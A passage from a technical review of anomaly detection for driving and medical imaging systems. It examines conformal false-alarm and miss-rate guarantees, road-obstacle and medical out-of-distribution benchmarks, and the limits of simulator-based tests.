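$$\frac{\alpha}{\pi + \alpha(1-\pi)}.$$

At a 1% level, with the same 5% of diseased images, the worst-case figure is only 17%. Real anomalies may be easier to tell from normal images than this worst case assumes. Balachandran's recalibration method averaged 4.2% false alarms when 10% was allowed, and caught about two thirds as many anomalies as a threshold set with labels would have. Labelling a few hundred recent images would avoid the problem.

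### A valid false-alarm rate with almost no detection

None of these methods bounds the rate of missed anomalies. A detector that ignores its input and assigns a random score still has valid p-values. At the 1% level it flags 1% of normal inputs and 1% of anomalies, and it has the same false-alarm guarantee as the best detector available. Magesh and colleagues point out that detection cannot be guaranteed without prior information about the anomalies, which the impossibility theorems also imply.

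Balachandran's experiments include detectors that keep learning after release. Such a detector stores the inputs that look most anomalous and scores new inputs partly by how much they resemble the stored ones. When anomalies are rare and arrive in bursts, most batches contain none, but the detector still stores the most unusual inputs, which are normal. Other normal inputs then resemble the stored ones, so the detector stores more of them. In these conditions, more than 90% of the stored "anomalies" were normal, and AUROC fell by 0.163 on average.

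His remedy, WARDEN, compares each candidate for the store with a fixed set of normal examples, so past mistakes cannot cause new ones. It also flags inputs by their conformal p-values, with a nominal level of 10% split between two scores. He tested it by moving the features of each anomaly part of the way towards those of the nearest normal example:

| Share of the distance moved | Average false-alarm rate | Detection rate |
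|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.8% | 61.5% |
| 25% | 4.9% | 21.6% |
| 50% | 4.5% | 4.1% |
| 75% | 4.5% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 0.4% |

The guarantee held throughout because it concerns normal inputs, which the attack did not change. By the end, flagging 4.5% of inputs at random would have caught about 11 times as many anomalies as WARDEN did, probably because an anomaly moved almost onto a normal example lies closer to the normal data than most new normal inputs do.

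The attack changed features directly, so it is unclear whether anyone could produce images with those features. Even without an attacker, some diseases may have this effect, as with the network whose features for dogs overlapped with those for cats. A hospital that monitored only the false-alarm rate would not notice the problem.

### Bounding misses with recorded failures

A developer who has examples of what the detector must catch can calibrate on those instead of on normal inputs. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) does this for a system that warns drivers of danger. Software predicts how the surrounding traffic will move and computes a safety score, such as the predicted distance to the nearest car. A situation counts as unsafe if the actual distance later falls below a set limit, and a miss is an unsafe situation without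 a warning. Because the system detects danger instead of unfamiliarity, it avoids flagging harmless novelties like the black ceilings.

Suppose the company has recorded 19 unsafe situations and issues a warning whenever a new situation's safety score is no higher than the highest of their scores. If a new unsafe situation is exchangeable with the recorded ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It escapes a warning only if it scores higher than all the others, so the miss rate is at most 1 in 20, or 5%.

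For $M$ recorded failures and a threshold that lets through roughly a share $\epsilon$ of them, Luo and colleagues prove a bound of

$$\epsilon + \frac{1}{M+1}.$$

They suggest collecting slightly more failures than the minimum, or about 30 for a 5% bound. They also prove that too few failures make false alarms unavoidable. With $M$ failures, any rule based only on the ranking has a false-alarm rate of at least $1-(M+1)\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is now the required miss rate. For nine failures and a 5% miss rate, this lower bound is 50%.

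The calculation uses only the failures, so the company can record dangerous situations more often than they occur on the road without invalidating the bound. A poor safety score does not invalidate it either, but it makes the system useless by causing too many false alarms, the opposite problem from the random detector above. Luo and colleagues showed this with a system that warns when a robot arm is about to fail to pick up an object. With a trained network's score and a 5% target, the miss rate was 5% and the false-alarm rate 11%. When they replaced the score with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within its bound, but the system raised an alarm in 90% to 95% of successful attempts.

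On nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives in Boston and Singapore, calibration used 50 to 70 unsafe examples. The miss rate stayed within the bound, and the false alarm rate was well below 1%.

### Whose miss rate is below 5%

Luo and colleagues argue that their method needs far fewer failures than conventional statistics, about $1/\epsilon$ instead of $1/\epsilon^2$. The comparison is too favourable because they calculate the conventional requirement with a general inequality that is loose for small error rates. For a 5% miss rate with 95% confidence, that inequality requires about 600 failures. The Beta distribution gives a much lower number. If the failures are independent and the threshold is set at the safest-looking of $M$ failures, the true miss rate exceeds 5% with probability $0.95^M$, which first falls below 5% at $M = 59$.

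Setting the threshold with 59 failures gives a stronger guarantee than setting it with 19. With 19, the miss rate averages 5% across many companies, but about 38% of them would have a true rate above 5%. With 59, a company can be 95% confident that its own threshold has a miss rate of at most 5%.

In repeated trials on a second driving dataset, with about 50 unsafe examples and a 4% target, the measured miss rate had a variance of 0.0019. The standard deviation was therefore 4.4 percentage points, which is more than the target itself, although Luo and colleagues describe the variance as very low. Independent failures in samples this small would produce a similar spread, so the figure supports their claim that the misses were not strongly correlated. But the figure does not show that a company with one such calibration set would have a miss rate close to 4%.

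Most drivers face at most one collision, so a guarantee that holds on average gives them roughly the information they want. A manufacturer with a large fleet has to worry that one cause, such as a snowstorm, will make the warnings fail in many cars on the same day. The guarantee allows this as long as the average failure rate is low enough.

Recorded failures are scarce, so the miss rate a method can guarantee depends on how it uses them. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a nearest-neighbour method that learns from and calibrates on the same 25 unsafe quadcopter flights. The lowest miss rate it can guarantee is 1/26, or 3.8%. A conventional classifier that has to reserve ten of those flights for calibration can guarantee no lower than 1/11, or 9.1%. Adding records of safe flights reduced false alarms without affecting the guarantee.

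### Why the bound covers only failures like those collected

The rank argument requires the next failure to be exchangeable with the recorded ones. If all the recorded failures are cars cutting in, the bound does not cover a mattress in the lane. The software may predict no conflict and give the situation a higher safety score than any recorded failure. Likewise, a clinic with 59 scans of one rare disease can bound the miss rate for that disease, but not for one it has never seen.

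Even for recorded kinds of failure, the bound applies only to the average miss rate across them. Suppose 95% of failures involve other cars and 5% involve pedestrians at night. A system that warns of all the car failures but none of the pedestrian failures has a miss rate of 5%. In a city where pedestrians account for 20% of failures, the same system's miss rate rises to 20%, although it treats each kind of failure as before.

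The company can prevent this by calibrating separately for each kind of failure, but it needs at least 19 examples of each kind to guarantee 5% on average, or 59 to guarantee 5% with 95% confidence. Luo and colleagues suggest that future work develop separate guarantees for conditions such as rain, and note that the method would have to work with little data.

Collecting new failures also becomes harder once the system is in use. An unsafe situation is defined by what would have happened without a warning, so if a driver brakes after a warning and nothing happens, the company cannot tell whether the warning prevented a collision or was a false alarm. Failures without a warning are easier to recognise, but a calibration set of only these would no longer represent all failures. The company could avoid this problem by running an updated system silently in some cars and recording what happens,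 provided that the drivers of those cars keep the protection they already have.

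## Experiments with driving data and simulators

Real failures are slow and dangerous to collect, so researchers mostly test cars' anomaly detectors on photographs of unusual scenes and in simulators. These tests measure error rates for particular anomalies. Some also check whether the conformal false-alarm guarantee holds for video, where it needs extra assumptions.

### How the pixel-level tests work

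A car's camera software often performs semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel of an image to a class such as road, car or person. Researchers usually train segmentation networks on Cityscapes, a collection of European street scenes whose benchmark has 19 classes. An anomaly detector for such a network gives each pixel a score, so testing it requires images with labelled anomalous pixels.

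Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019) introduced the first public test of this kind in *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*. For one part, they pasted cats, sofas, boats and other objects from ordinary photographs into Cityscapes scenes. Pasting can leave traces that a network learns to recognise, so another part uses real photographs of small objects lying in the road. They kept most of the test images hidden because a developer with both the normal images and the anomalies could train a classifier to tell those two collections apart, and that classifier might not detect other anomalies.

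*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark with two tracks that uses only real photographs and keeps the labels hidden. The anomaly track has 100 images from the web showing objects that fit none of the 19 classes, such as animals or unknown vehicles, anywhere in the scene. A car in a new colour doesn't count. The obstacle track has 327 images showing things like stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps on the road. Its scoring ignores everything off the road and counts any object on the road as an obstacle, whether or not its class is known. This definition suits a car better, because the car must avoid an object such as a rickshaw whether or not it belongs to a known class, which is often unclear.

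Obstacles cover only 0.12% of the pixels on the obstacle track, while normal road covers 39%. If a detector catches 95% of obstacle pixels and raises false alarms on 1% of road pixels, only 23% of the pixels it flags belong to obstacles. If it raises false alarms on 0.04% of road pixels, that figure rises to 88%. Because AUROC barely differs between these two cases, researchers report average precision, which is the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous, averaged over thresholds. They also report the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of anomalous pixels.

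### What the best scores hide

*Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) compares published methods on the obstacle track and on LostAndFound, an older German collection of images of objects on the road. The object score in the table rises when a method covers whole obstacles and falls when it flags patches that match none. A score that counted pixels instead could give one large obstacle as much weight as dozens of small ones.

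| Method | Obstacle track: average precision | False alarms at 95% detection | Object score | LostAndFound: average precision | False alarms at 95% detection | Object score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | 95.1% | 0.08% | 57.4% | 79.3% | 22.6% | 59.3% |
| UEM | 94.4% | 0.10% | 43.3% | 81.0% | 1.5% | 46.5% |
| LR | 92.0% | 0.20% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 100% | 72.6% |
| PixOOD | 88.9% | 0.30% | 50.8% | 85.1% | 4.5% | 44.4% |
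| Softmax confidence | 15.7% | 16.6% | 6.3% | 30.1% | 33.2% | 10.3% |

All the newer methods are far better than softmax confidence, but none is best overall. RbA has the highest average precision on the obstacle track, but its false-alarm rate is almost 300 times as high on LostAndFound as on that track, even though LostAndFound's images resemble Cityscapes more closely. LR is best at finding whole objects, but on LostAndFound it would have to flag every road pixel to catch 95% of the anomalous pixels. LR relies on a general model that outlines only the objects it is prompted to find, so it probably doesn't outline some obstacles at all.

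Shoeb and colleagues also explain why these scores overstate how well the methods would work in a car. The benchmarks specify in advance where the road is, which a car would have to detect. They discard flagged regions smaller than 50 pixels, which hides small false alarms but can also remove correctly detected small obstacles. The object scores on the obstacle track use the threshold that works best on the labelled test images, but a manufacturer has no such labels for the anomalies its cars will encounter.

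*SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) reached an average precision of 95.5% on the obstacle track, with a false-alarm rate of 0.04% at 95% detection. On the anomaly track it reached 95.9%, slightly below the 96.3% of an earlier method called UNO. SAFe estimates how probable each location's features are under each known class, then averages the scores within segments outlined by SAM3, a general segmentation model. It also uses SAM3 to find road, pavement, terrain, vegetation and sky, and gives those areas the lowest anomaly score in the image.

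The last step is risky because if SAM3 mistakes a grey mattress for road, the mattress is rated the least anomalous thing in view. On the Fishyscapes photographs of real objects, the two SAM3 steps raised average precision from 60.4% to 81.3%, but also raised the false-alarm rate at 95% detection from 2.5% to 11.0%. The hardest obstacles apparently became harder to separate from the background.

SAFe succeeds despite Le Lan and Dinh's objection to density models, but its experiments support their point that the choice of coordinates matters. With the same network design, features learned without labels gave an average precision of 68.7%, compared with 51.9% for features learned from ImageNet labels. The method is slow, taking 7.7 seconds per image on a workstation graphics card. A car at 50 km/h travels 107 metres in that time.

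### The same networks in other cities

*Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2024) tests what happens when the entire street scene changes. The researchers took three networks trained on Cityscapes and ran them on images from that dataset and three other driving datasets. They computed the Mahalanobis distance between each pixel's class probabilities and those of correctly classified training pixels, and rejected pixels whose distance was too large.

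They then set a hypothetical safety requirement that the network keep at least half of the pixels, with a risk of at most 15% on those it kept. They defined risk as one minus the IoU, which is the overlap between the predicted and true areas of a class, divided by the area the two cover together.

| Images | IoU before rejecting pixels | Pixels kept at 15% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, validation set | 80.1–82.5% | 98.2–99.2% |
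| KITTI-360, validation set (Karlsruhe) | 70.9–74.7% | 46.4–93.5% |
| A2D2 (south-east Germany) | 52.8–68.8% | 0.01–42.7% |
| BDD100K, United States | 46.9–57.5% | 0.06–0.6% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 42.0–57.3% | 0.01–0.16% |

On the American images, even the best network had to reject more than 99% of pixels to meet the limit, so a car relying on this detector could use almost none of the image. The detector also became less useful where it was most needed. Across the three networks, its AUROC fell from 0.88–0.89 on the Cityscapes validation images to 0.61–0.73 on the American ones. For one network, stricter rejection sometimes increased the risk because it removed more correct pixels than wrong ones.

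These figures are optimistic in that Henriksson and colleagues varied the threshold separately within each image's range of distances, which they acknowledge is infeasible online. But the figures may be too harsh in other respects. A2D2 divides some classes more finely than Cityscapes, for example by separating cobblestones from normal street, so some errors may reflect labelling rather than driving conditions. Some BDD100K cameras also don't face forward.

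Later work has reduced this problem for some methods. Delić and colleagues report results on ISSU, a larger benchmark that lets developers train on either its own images or Cityscapes. On the static part of its obstacle test, UNO's false-alarm rate at 95% detection was 1.2% after training on ISSU images and 90.8% after training on Cityscapes. SAFe's rate barely changed, at 1.5% and 1.7% respectively, presumably because its features come from networks trained on far more varied images.

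Anomalies elsewhere in the scene remain difficult to detect. After training on Cityscapes, SAFe had an average precision of 28.7% on the temporal part of ISSU's anomaly test, with 20.4% false alarms at 95% detection. UNO had an average precision of 37.2% with 92.4% false alarms, although it had scored 96.3% and 2.0% on the anomaly track of SegmentMeIfYouCan. Near-perfect scores on that track are therefore a poor predictor of performance on other streets.

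### Adding lidar

Lidar measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses and produces a three-dimensional point cloud. The review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) describes it as promising for detecting anomalies because the points capture shape in detail and depend little on lighting. A camera-based detector may mistake a grey mattress for the road at dusk, or a drawing on the road for an object. Lidar can distinguish the mattress from the drawing by height, without identifying either.

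Small objects are still hard to detect with lidar because few laser pulses hit them. Chan and colleagues describe a lidar-guided test set from India whose obstacles cover on average 0.03% of the image, less than a third of the average in their own obstacle track. That test set shows only six types of obstacle in two scenes, however. Most tests of three-dimensional detectors use general driving datasets such as KITTI and nuScenes, or the open-source driving simulator CARLA. Shoeb and colleagues want new benchmarks to include at least camera, lidar and radar data, to better reflect the complexity of real roads.

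### Why video breaks the proof

All of these tests treat images separately, but a car receives them as a stream. Feng, Ng and Easwaran (2021), in *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications*, noted that earlier detectors based on autoencoders had worked well only on standalone images from the same dataset as the training images.

The conformal p-value ranks a new score among the calibration scores. It requires the new input to be exchangeable with the calibration set, meaning that reordering the inputs would not change their joint distribution. Frames recorded a twentieth of a second apart violate this requirement because they show nearly the same scene, and so resemble each other much more than they resemble frames from other drives.

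Suppose a car passes an odd but harmless shopfront, and ten successive frames each get a p-value of 0.1. Fisher's method, which assumes the p-values are independent, combines them into a single p-value of 0.0008. But the frames are nearly identical and together contain little more evidence than one, so the correct value is close to 0.1. A detector using Fisher's method at the 1% level would raise a false alarm for every car that drives down that street.

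### Combining p-values while braking

Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, combine $N$ p-values into

$$M = \int_0^1 \prod_{k=1}^{N} \epsilon\, p_k^{\epsilon-1}\, d\epsilon,$$

which grows when many of them are small. A single p-value of 0.01 gives about 4.5, and ten of them give about 180 million. If the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, $M$ averages 1, so the probability that it exceeds 100 is at most 1%. In principle, this restores a false-alarm guarantee for each window.

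Cai and Koutsoukos built two detectors on this idea. One trains a network to map normal frames close to a central point, scores each frame by its distance from that point, and combines the p-values of the last $N$ frames. They acknowledge that successive frames are correlated, but assume that frames within a short window differ only by random noise, which would make them exchangeable with each other. Exchangeability within the window is not enough, because the frames must also be exchangeable with the calibration frames. For example, ten views of the shopfront are exchangeable with each other but may all be unusual.

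The other detector uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a probability distribution over short codes and rebuilds images from codes drawn from that distribution. The detector rebuilds a single frame $N$ times and turns each reconstruction error into a p-value. Cai and Koutsoukos treat these p-values as independent, but all $N$ errors are measured against the same frame. In one normal run, the car passed a speed-limit sign that the network reconstructed badly, and the p-values fell together.

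Both detectors were tested on an emergency braking system in the CARLA simulator. The car approaches a stopped vehicle at 90 to 100 km/h from about 100 metres away, and a neural network estimates the distance from camera images. The training images contained light rain, up to 20 on the simulator's scale of 0 to 100, and anything above 20 was defined as anomalous. The rain exceeded this level in 92 of 200 runs. In one of these, the distance estimate was wrong by almost 11 metres and the car crashed.

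Depending on their settings, the detectors raised false alarms in zero to two of the 108 normal runs. They missed none of the 92 anomalous runs. Average delays ranged from 12 to 21 frames (0.6 to 1.04 seconds), during which the car travels roughly 16 to 28 metres at its initial speed. These are good results, but Cai and Koutsoukos chose the thresholds by searching for an average delay below 25 frames, not from the bound on $M$. Even if they had chosen the thresholds on separate runs, zero misses in 92 would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to 3.2% at 95% confidence.

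One setting suggests that the p-values were far from independent. With windows of 20 frames and a threshold of 16, which appears to apply to the logarithm of $M$, independence would allow at most one false alarm in 8.9 million windows. One of the 108 normal runs produced a false alarm, although the runs contained only something like 15,000 windows in total. The false alarm may also have occurred because the p-values were computed without the 1 in the numerator, so they can be zero, which makes $M$ infinite.

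The detectors also differ in speed. The distance-based detector took about 2 milliseconds per frame. The autoencoder took 19 milliseconds with five reconstructions. With 20, it took 75 milliseconds, which is longer than the 50 milliseconds between frames.

### CODiT: recognising a wrong sequence

Some anomalies are invisible in any single frame. If a camera freezes and repeats one image, every frame looks normal, as do most frames of a car that has begun to skid. *CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) therefore scores windows of 16 frames.

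CODiT trains a network on normal driving to identify how a window of data has been altered: played at double speed, reversed, shuffled, reversed only in its second half, or left unchanged. The network's error is the anomaly score. If a camera freezes, the reversed, shuffled and original windows are identical, so the network cannot distinguish them. CODiT applies 20 randomly chosen changes to each window, computes a p-value for each change and combines the p-values with Fisher's method.

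Kaur and colleagues take only one randomly chosen window from each recorded drive to avoid dependence among the calibration examples. This is a sound way to handle video, but it requires many drives. Their simulated weather test had 13 calibration drives, so no single p-value could be lower than 1/14, or 7.1%. Reaching 1% would require 99 drives.

The theorem bounds the probability of a false alarm on one window by the chosen level. The proof treats the 20 p-values as independent because the changes and the calibration windows are drawn separately. But all 20 p-values are computed from the same window, and a normal window that is hard to recognise in one order may be hard in every order. In the extreme case where all 20 are equal, Fisher's method at a nominal 5% level would flag 25% of normal windows.

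The actual dependence seems to have been milder. In repeated tests with five p-values and about 860 calibration windows, the average false-alarm rate matched nominal levels from 5% to 50%. These results are evidence for those drives, but they don't prove that the rate will always hold. Kaur and colleagues also point out that even their theorem doesn't cover a stream unless every window gets a fresh calibration set, which is impractical. With a fixed set, the average false-alarm rate might exceed the nominal level.

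For the weather test, they recorded 27 clear-weather drives in CARLA and used image-editing software to add gradually worsening weather or darkness. They also ran Cai and Koutsoukos's autoencoder detector on the same drives:

| Added condition | AUROC, Cai and Koutsoukos | AUROC, CODiT | CODiT's detection rate | CODiT's delay in windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.520 | 0.997 | 98.1% | 0 |
| Snow | 0.532 | 0.967 | 86.5% | 0 |
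| Night | 0.509 | 0.989 | 94.6% | 1.4 |

The paper gives both 5% and 10% as the false alarm rate allowed for its detection rates, and 5% for its delays. The older detector did little better than chance, although it had caught every anomalous run in its creators' own rain test. The two tests used the same simulator but different drives, types of weather and training data, and researchers testing a rival method may have tuned it less carefully than its creators did.

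CODiT also achieved an AUROC of 0.908 with five p-values on real recordings of skidding cars. Using three types of change instead of five lowered the AUROC to between 0.848 and 0.877.

### A bound that refers to the autoencoder's distribution

The guarantees for Cai and Koutsoukos's detectors and for CODiT concern false alarms. In *PAC-Based Formal Verification for Out-of-Distribution Data Detection*, Prashant and Easwaran (2022) instead aim to bound a detector's error on unfamiliar inputs with a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, which means that the error is at most $\epsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$. They place conformal limits on a variational autoencoder's features, sample from the autoencoder's distribution over codes, and count how often the samples violate the limits. They then check the resulting bound on data from CARLA.

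Sampling codes takes very little compute, so a developer could draw millions and make $\epsilon$ tiny. But the bound is for codes drawn from the autoencoder's distribution. It would apply to anomalies on the road only if their codes followed that distribution, and nobody can check this for anomalies that nobody has recorded. A mattress might produce a code that the sampling almost never generates, or the same code as an empty road. The check in CARLA adds evidence about the scenes the simulator generated, but it doesn't remove the assumption about anomalies on the road.

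### Predicting collisions instead of flagging novelty

Unfamiliar inputs often do no harm. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) tested a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. When they changed gravity or the pole's mass and length, the cart's movements often became very unlike those in training, yet in many cases the pole stayed up. Hodge and colleagues describe a related approach that raises an alert when a learned controller violates a PAC-Bayes bound on how badly it should perform.

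Lin and colleagues' monitor uses a vehicle's last five positions, speeds and headings to predict the next five. It computes how close the vehicle will come to an obstacle, subtracts the required clearance and a safety margin, and raises an alarm if the result is negative. The margin comes from adaptive conformal prediction, which adjusts its own error level after every step:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \gamma(\delta - e_t).$$

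Here $e_t$ is 1 if the prediction was too optimistic by more than the margin and 0 otherwise. With their values $\delta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.005$, each error lowers $\delta_t$ by 0.0045, which widens the margin, and each success raises it by 0.0005. These changes cancel out when one prediction in ten is an error.

This guarantee holds for any sequence of inputs, exchangeable or not, but it covers only the average over time. Over $T$ steps, the share of errors is at most $0.1 + 21/T$. This bound is 20.5% for 200 steps and 11% for 2,100. Errors can still cluster in the moments before a collision. Lin and colleagues observed sudden drops in the share of safe states where driving was difficult, such as at sharp corners.

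The monitor was tested on a simulated model car in a narrow hallway and on a simulated race car among other vehicles. The unfamiliar conditions included the loss of five of the model car's 21 lidar rays and more traffic than the race car had encountered in training.

| Condition | Method | Violations detected | Alarms that were correct | Warning, out of 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five lidar rays missing | Prediction without a margin | 48% | 100% | 2.9 |
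| Five lidar rays missing | Adaptive margin | 56% | 92% | 3.1 |
| Five lidar rays missing | Adaptive margin and retraining | 94% | 76% | 4.8 |
| Five other vehicles | Prediction without a margin | 82% | 71% | 4.2 |
| Five other vehicles | Adaptive margin | 97% | 54% | 4.9 |
| Five other vehicles | Adaptive margin and retraining | 98% | 59% | 4.9 |

When lidar rays were missing, the adaptive margin helped little, since an ordinary conformal margin also detected 56% of violations. Almost all the improvement came from retraining the predictor on runs where it had made large errors. A car would have to drive in the new condition to collect such data, so retraining would not help the first time a sensor fails.

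The monitor also assumes perfect knowledge of the map, the vehicle's position and every obstacle. If the camera network classifies the mattress as road, the monitor will not predict a collision with it. The monitor could therefore complement, but not replace, a detector of unfamiliar objects.

### Whether a flag prevents a crash

Neither of these studies includes a closed-loop test, in which an alarm changes what the vehicle does. Lin and colleagues score the alarms while the controller keeps driving as before, and Cai and Koutsoukos stop the simulation at the first alarm. Their results therefore don't show whether the alarms would reduce collisions. Shoeb and colleagues likewise found little research on how detecting unfamiliar objects affects planning.

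In another experiment, Cai and Koutsoukos painted black lines on a simulated road to mislead a car that steers directly from camera images. The car crashed in 69 of 105 runs, and both detectors flagged the lines in all 105. A fallback triggered by either detector could therefore have prevented at most 69 crashes, and it would also have intervened in the 36 runs that ended safely. How many crashes a real fallback would prevent depends on the time available to react and on whether braking causes other collisions.

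Researchers could measure the fallback's effect on crashes by running every scenario twice from the same starting conditions, once with the fallback and once without. They would have to include normal drives, because a detector that prevents crashes in heavy rain may cause rear-end collisions in good weather.

Vision-language models, which learn from images and text, might improve the choice of fallback. Shoeb and colleagues point out that an animal on the road requires a different response than lost cargo, and an anomaly score alone cannot distinguish them. Delić and colleagues cite work by Sinha and colleagues (2024) that uses large language models for real-time anomaly detection and reactive planning.

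Most recent evidence on road scenes, however, concerns detecting anomalous pixels. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and needs no retraining. It reached an average precision of 92.8% on the anomaly track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, with a false-alarm rate of 2.9% when detecting 95% of anomalous pixels. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) improved an existing detector's average precision on the same track by 6.4 points. Neither result shows that a car would make a safer manoeuvre, or that the model would produce its output in time.

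### What a simulator can and cannot establish

These simulations include only anomalies that the researchers thought of. Cai and Koutsoukos used rain that changed only the camera images, not the car's grip or brakes. Kaur and colleagues used fog, snow, darkness and a frozen camera. A detector that catches all of these may still miss an object that nobody thought of, and more runs of the same scenarios would not reduce that risk. A threshold calibrated on simulated images also gives no guarantee about false alarms on real camera images, because these follow a different distribution.

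Real test scenes also depend on what their designers imagine, and they are often simpler than simulated ones. Shoeb and colleagues attribute the lack of complex scenes in existing datasets mainly to the safety precautions needed to record them. For example, it would be irresponsible to drop a mattress in front of a real car at 100 km/h to test its software. A simulator can repeat that scenario many times, changing only the light or the detector. It also records exactly when the anomaly began, which researchers need to know to measure detection delay in frames.

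A detector's failures in a simulator can be more informative than its successes. Kaur and colleagues found that detectors that examine frames separately performed poorly on the frozen camera. Each repeated frame is normal on its own, so these detectors should have the same weakness on real roads. A manufacturer can use simulated failures to reject a detector or to find scenarios worth staging on a test track, and can set the detector's false-alarm threshold with recordings from separate real drives.

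## Experiments with medical images and records

Medical researchers do not have to stage anomalies, because hospital archives already contain rare diseases, blurred scans and images from discarded equipment. But it is difficult to choose anomalies that differ from the normal images in only one respect. If the images of a disease also come from a different hospital, a detector that seems to recognise the disease may only be recognising the hospital.

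### What counts as anomalous in a diagnostic system

The crudest anomaly is an image from the wrong examination, such as a knee X-ray sent to a chest classifier. An image of the right body part may also be too poor to read because the patient moved or, in keyhole surgery, because smoke from burnt tissue hides the view. Even readable images look different when they come from new equipment or, in pathology, when the tissue is stained differently. Laboratories usually colour tissue with haematoxylin and eosin, which show its structure, but some slides carry stains that mark a particular protein, which make the same tumour look different.

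A scan can also be anomalous because the patient differs from the people in the normal data. One well-known test uses brain scans of healthy adults aged 22 to 35 as its normal data. The healthy brain of an 80-year-old is anomalous in this test because brains shrink with age.

A disease for which the model has no label is the hardest anomaly to detect, partly because it can change so little of the image, whereas a new scanner or stain alters nearly every pixel. In an otherwise normal brain scan of 256 × 256 × 256 voxels (three-dimensional pixels), a lesion ten voxels across fills about 520 of the 16.8 million voxels, or 0.003%. A rare cancer can be harder still to tell from a common one, because both may fill the slide with tumour and differ only in how the cells look.

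### The Medical Out-of-Distribution challenge

*MOOD 2020* (Zimmerer, Full and colleagues, 2022) describes a public competition for anomaly detectors. For training, entrants received 800 brain MRI scans and 550 abdominal CT scans with no apparent anomalies. They submitted programs, which the organisers ran on hidden test scans so that nobody could tune a detector to the anomalies. Most of the anomalies were artificial. The organisers inserted tumours or ordinary pictures into normal scans, shuffled pixels, blurred whole scans or left out slices. They also included a few real, rare conditions. The abdominal scans came from a bowel screening study, and the organisers counted polyps as normal because the training scans could contain them.

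The winning team, FPI, made artificial anomalies by taking the same patch from two patients' scans and blending the two in a random proportion. It then trained a network to recover that proportion at every pixel. Its average precision was 0.962 on brains and 0.874 on abdomens for whole scans, but only 0.449 and 0.394 for locating the anomaly within a scan.

The programs detected changes to a whole scan better than local changes. For some kinds of whole-scan damage, the best programs found 95% of the anomalies without flagging any normal scans. For most anomalies, particularly the local and medical ones, a doctor would still have had to inspect more than half of the scans to find 95% of them. Zimmerer and colleagues concluded that it was too early to recommend any of the programs for clinical practice.

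Tests on artificial anomalies may also overstate how well a method detects other anomalies. *Solving Sample-Level Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images* (2022) describes a method that needs no trained model and that only one entry beat in the 2022 Medical Out-of-Distribution (MOOD) challenge. The researchers rebuilt that entry and tested it on other kinds of change, where its AUROC on CT scans was only 0.56. They suggest that entrants had learned to exploit the known ways of making anomalies. *Achieving state-of-the-art performance in the Medical Out-of-Distribution (MOOD) challenge* (2023) describes another 2022 entry that relied on synthetic anomalies, though its designers tried to make them plausible.

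### OpenMIBOOD and the ranking of scores

Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) used real images from 14 datasets in *OpenMIBOOD*. They trained one classifier to recognise dividing cells in tumour tissue, another to identify the instrument in videos of gallbladder surgery, and a third to distinguish brains with Alzheimer's disease from healthy ones on MRI. For each classifier they chose three groups of unfamiliar images. The first group showed the same classes with a changed appearance, caused for example by smoke or a different scanner. The second group, near anomalies, included other tumour types, other surgical instruments, strokes and brain tumours. The third group, far anomalies, included cervical cells, bowel polyps and hearts.

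They then ran 24 detectors that all work with an already trained classifier. The table gives AUROCs for the near anomalies, and its last column gives the average share missed when 5% of normal images raise false alarms.

| Score | Tumour tissue | Surgery | Brain MRI | Average | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, all layers | 0.918 | 0.971 | 0.995 | 0.961 | 12.0% |
| ViM | 0.627 | 0.811 | 0.984 | 0.807 | 48.8% |
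| Mahalanobis distance, last features only | 0.632 | 0.765 | 0.962 | 0.786 | 51.3% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.616 | 0.554 | 0.977 | 0.716 | 62.6% |
| Softmax confidence | 0.559 | 0.502 | 0.535 | 0.532 | 91.7% |
| Energy | 0.569 | 0.402 | 0.494 | 0.488 | 92.3% |

On the ordinary photographs in ImageNet, scores computed from the classifier's outputs tend to do best, but on these medical images they were close to chance, and the best scores used internal features. ViM, which combines features and outputs, came closest to working on both. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less than photographs and have fewer classes, which may make the features of normal images more compact, but they do not establish the exact cause.

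Confidence failed to detect anomalies because the classifiers often assigned higher confidence to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. The surgical classifier's average confidence was 79% when it labeled normal images "grasper" and 94% when it gave that label to images of robotic instruments operating on pigs' kidneys.

The winning score combines distances from every layer of the network, using weights fitted to validation images that included anomalies. Gutbrod and colleagues also tuned the other methods on held-out images from the same near-anomaly datasets as the test images. A hospital has no such images for a disease it has never encountered, so these results are probably optimistic.

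The winning score also responds mainly to appearance. It separated one group of tumours almost perfectly when the species, scanner and institution all differed from those of the normal data. It did much worse on another tumour type from the same scanner and institution as the normal data, where only the disease differed. The near-perfect results on brains may have a similar cause. The stroke and tumour scans came from other collections, and ViM's AUROC was just as high, at 0.988, for scans that differed only in the scanner or the type of MRI.

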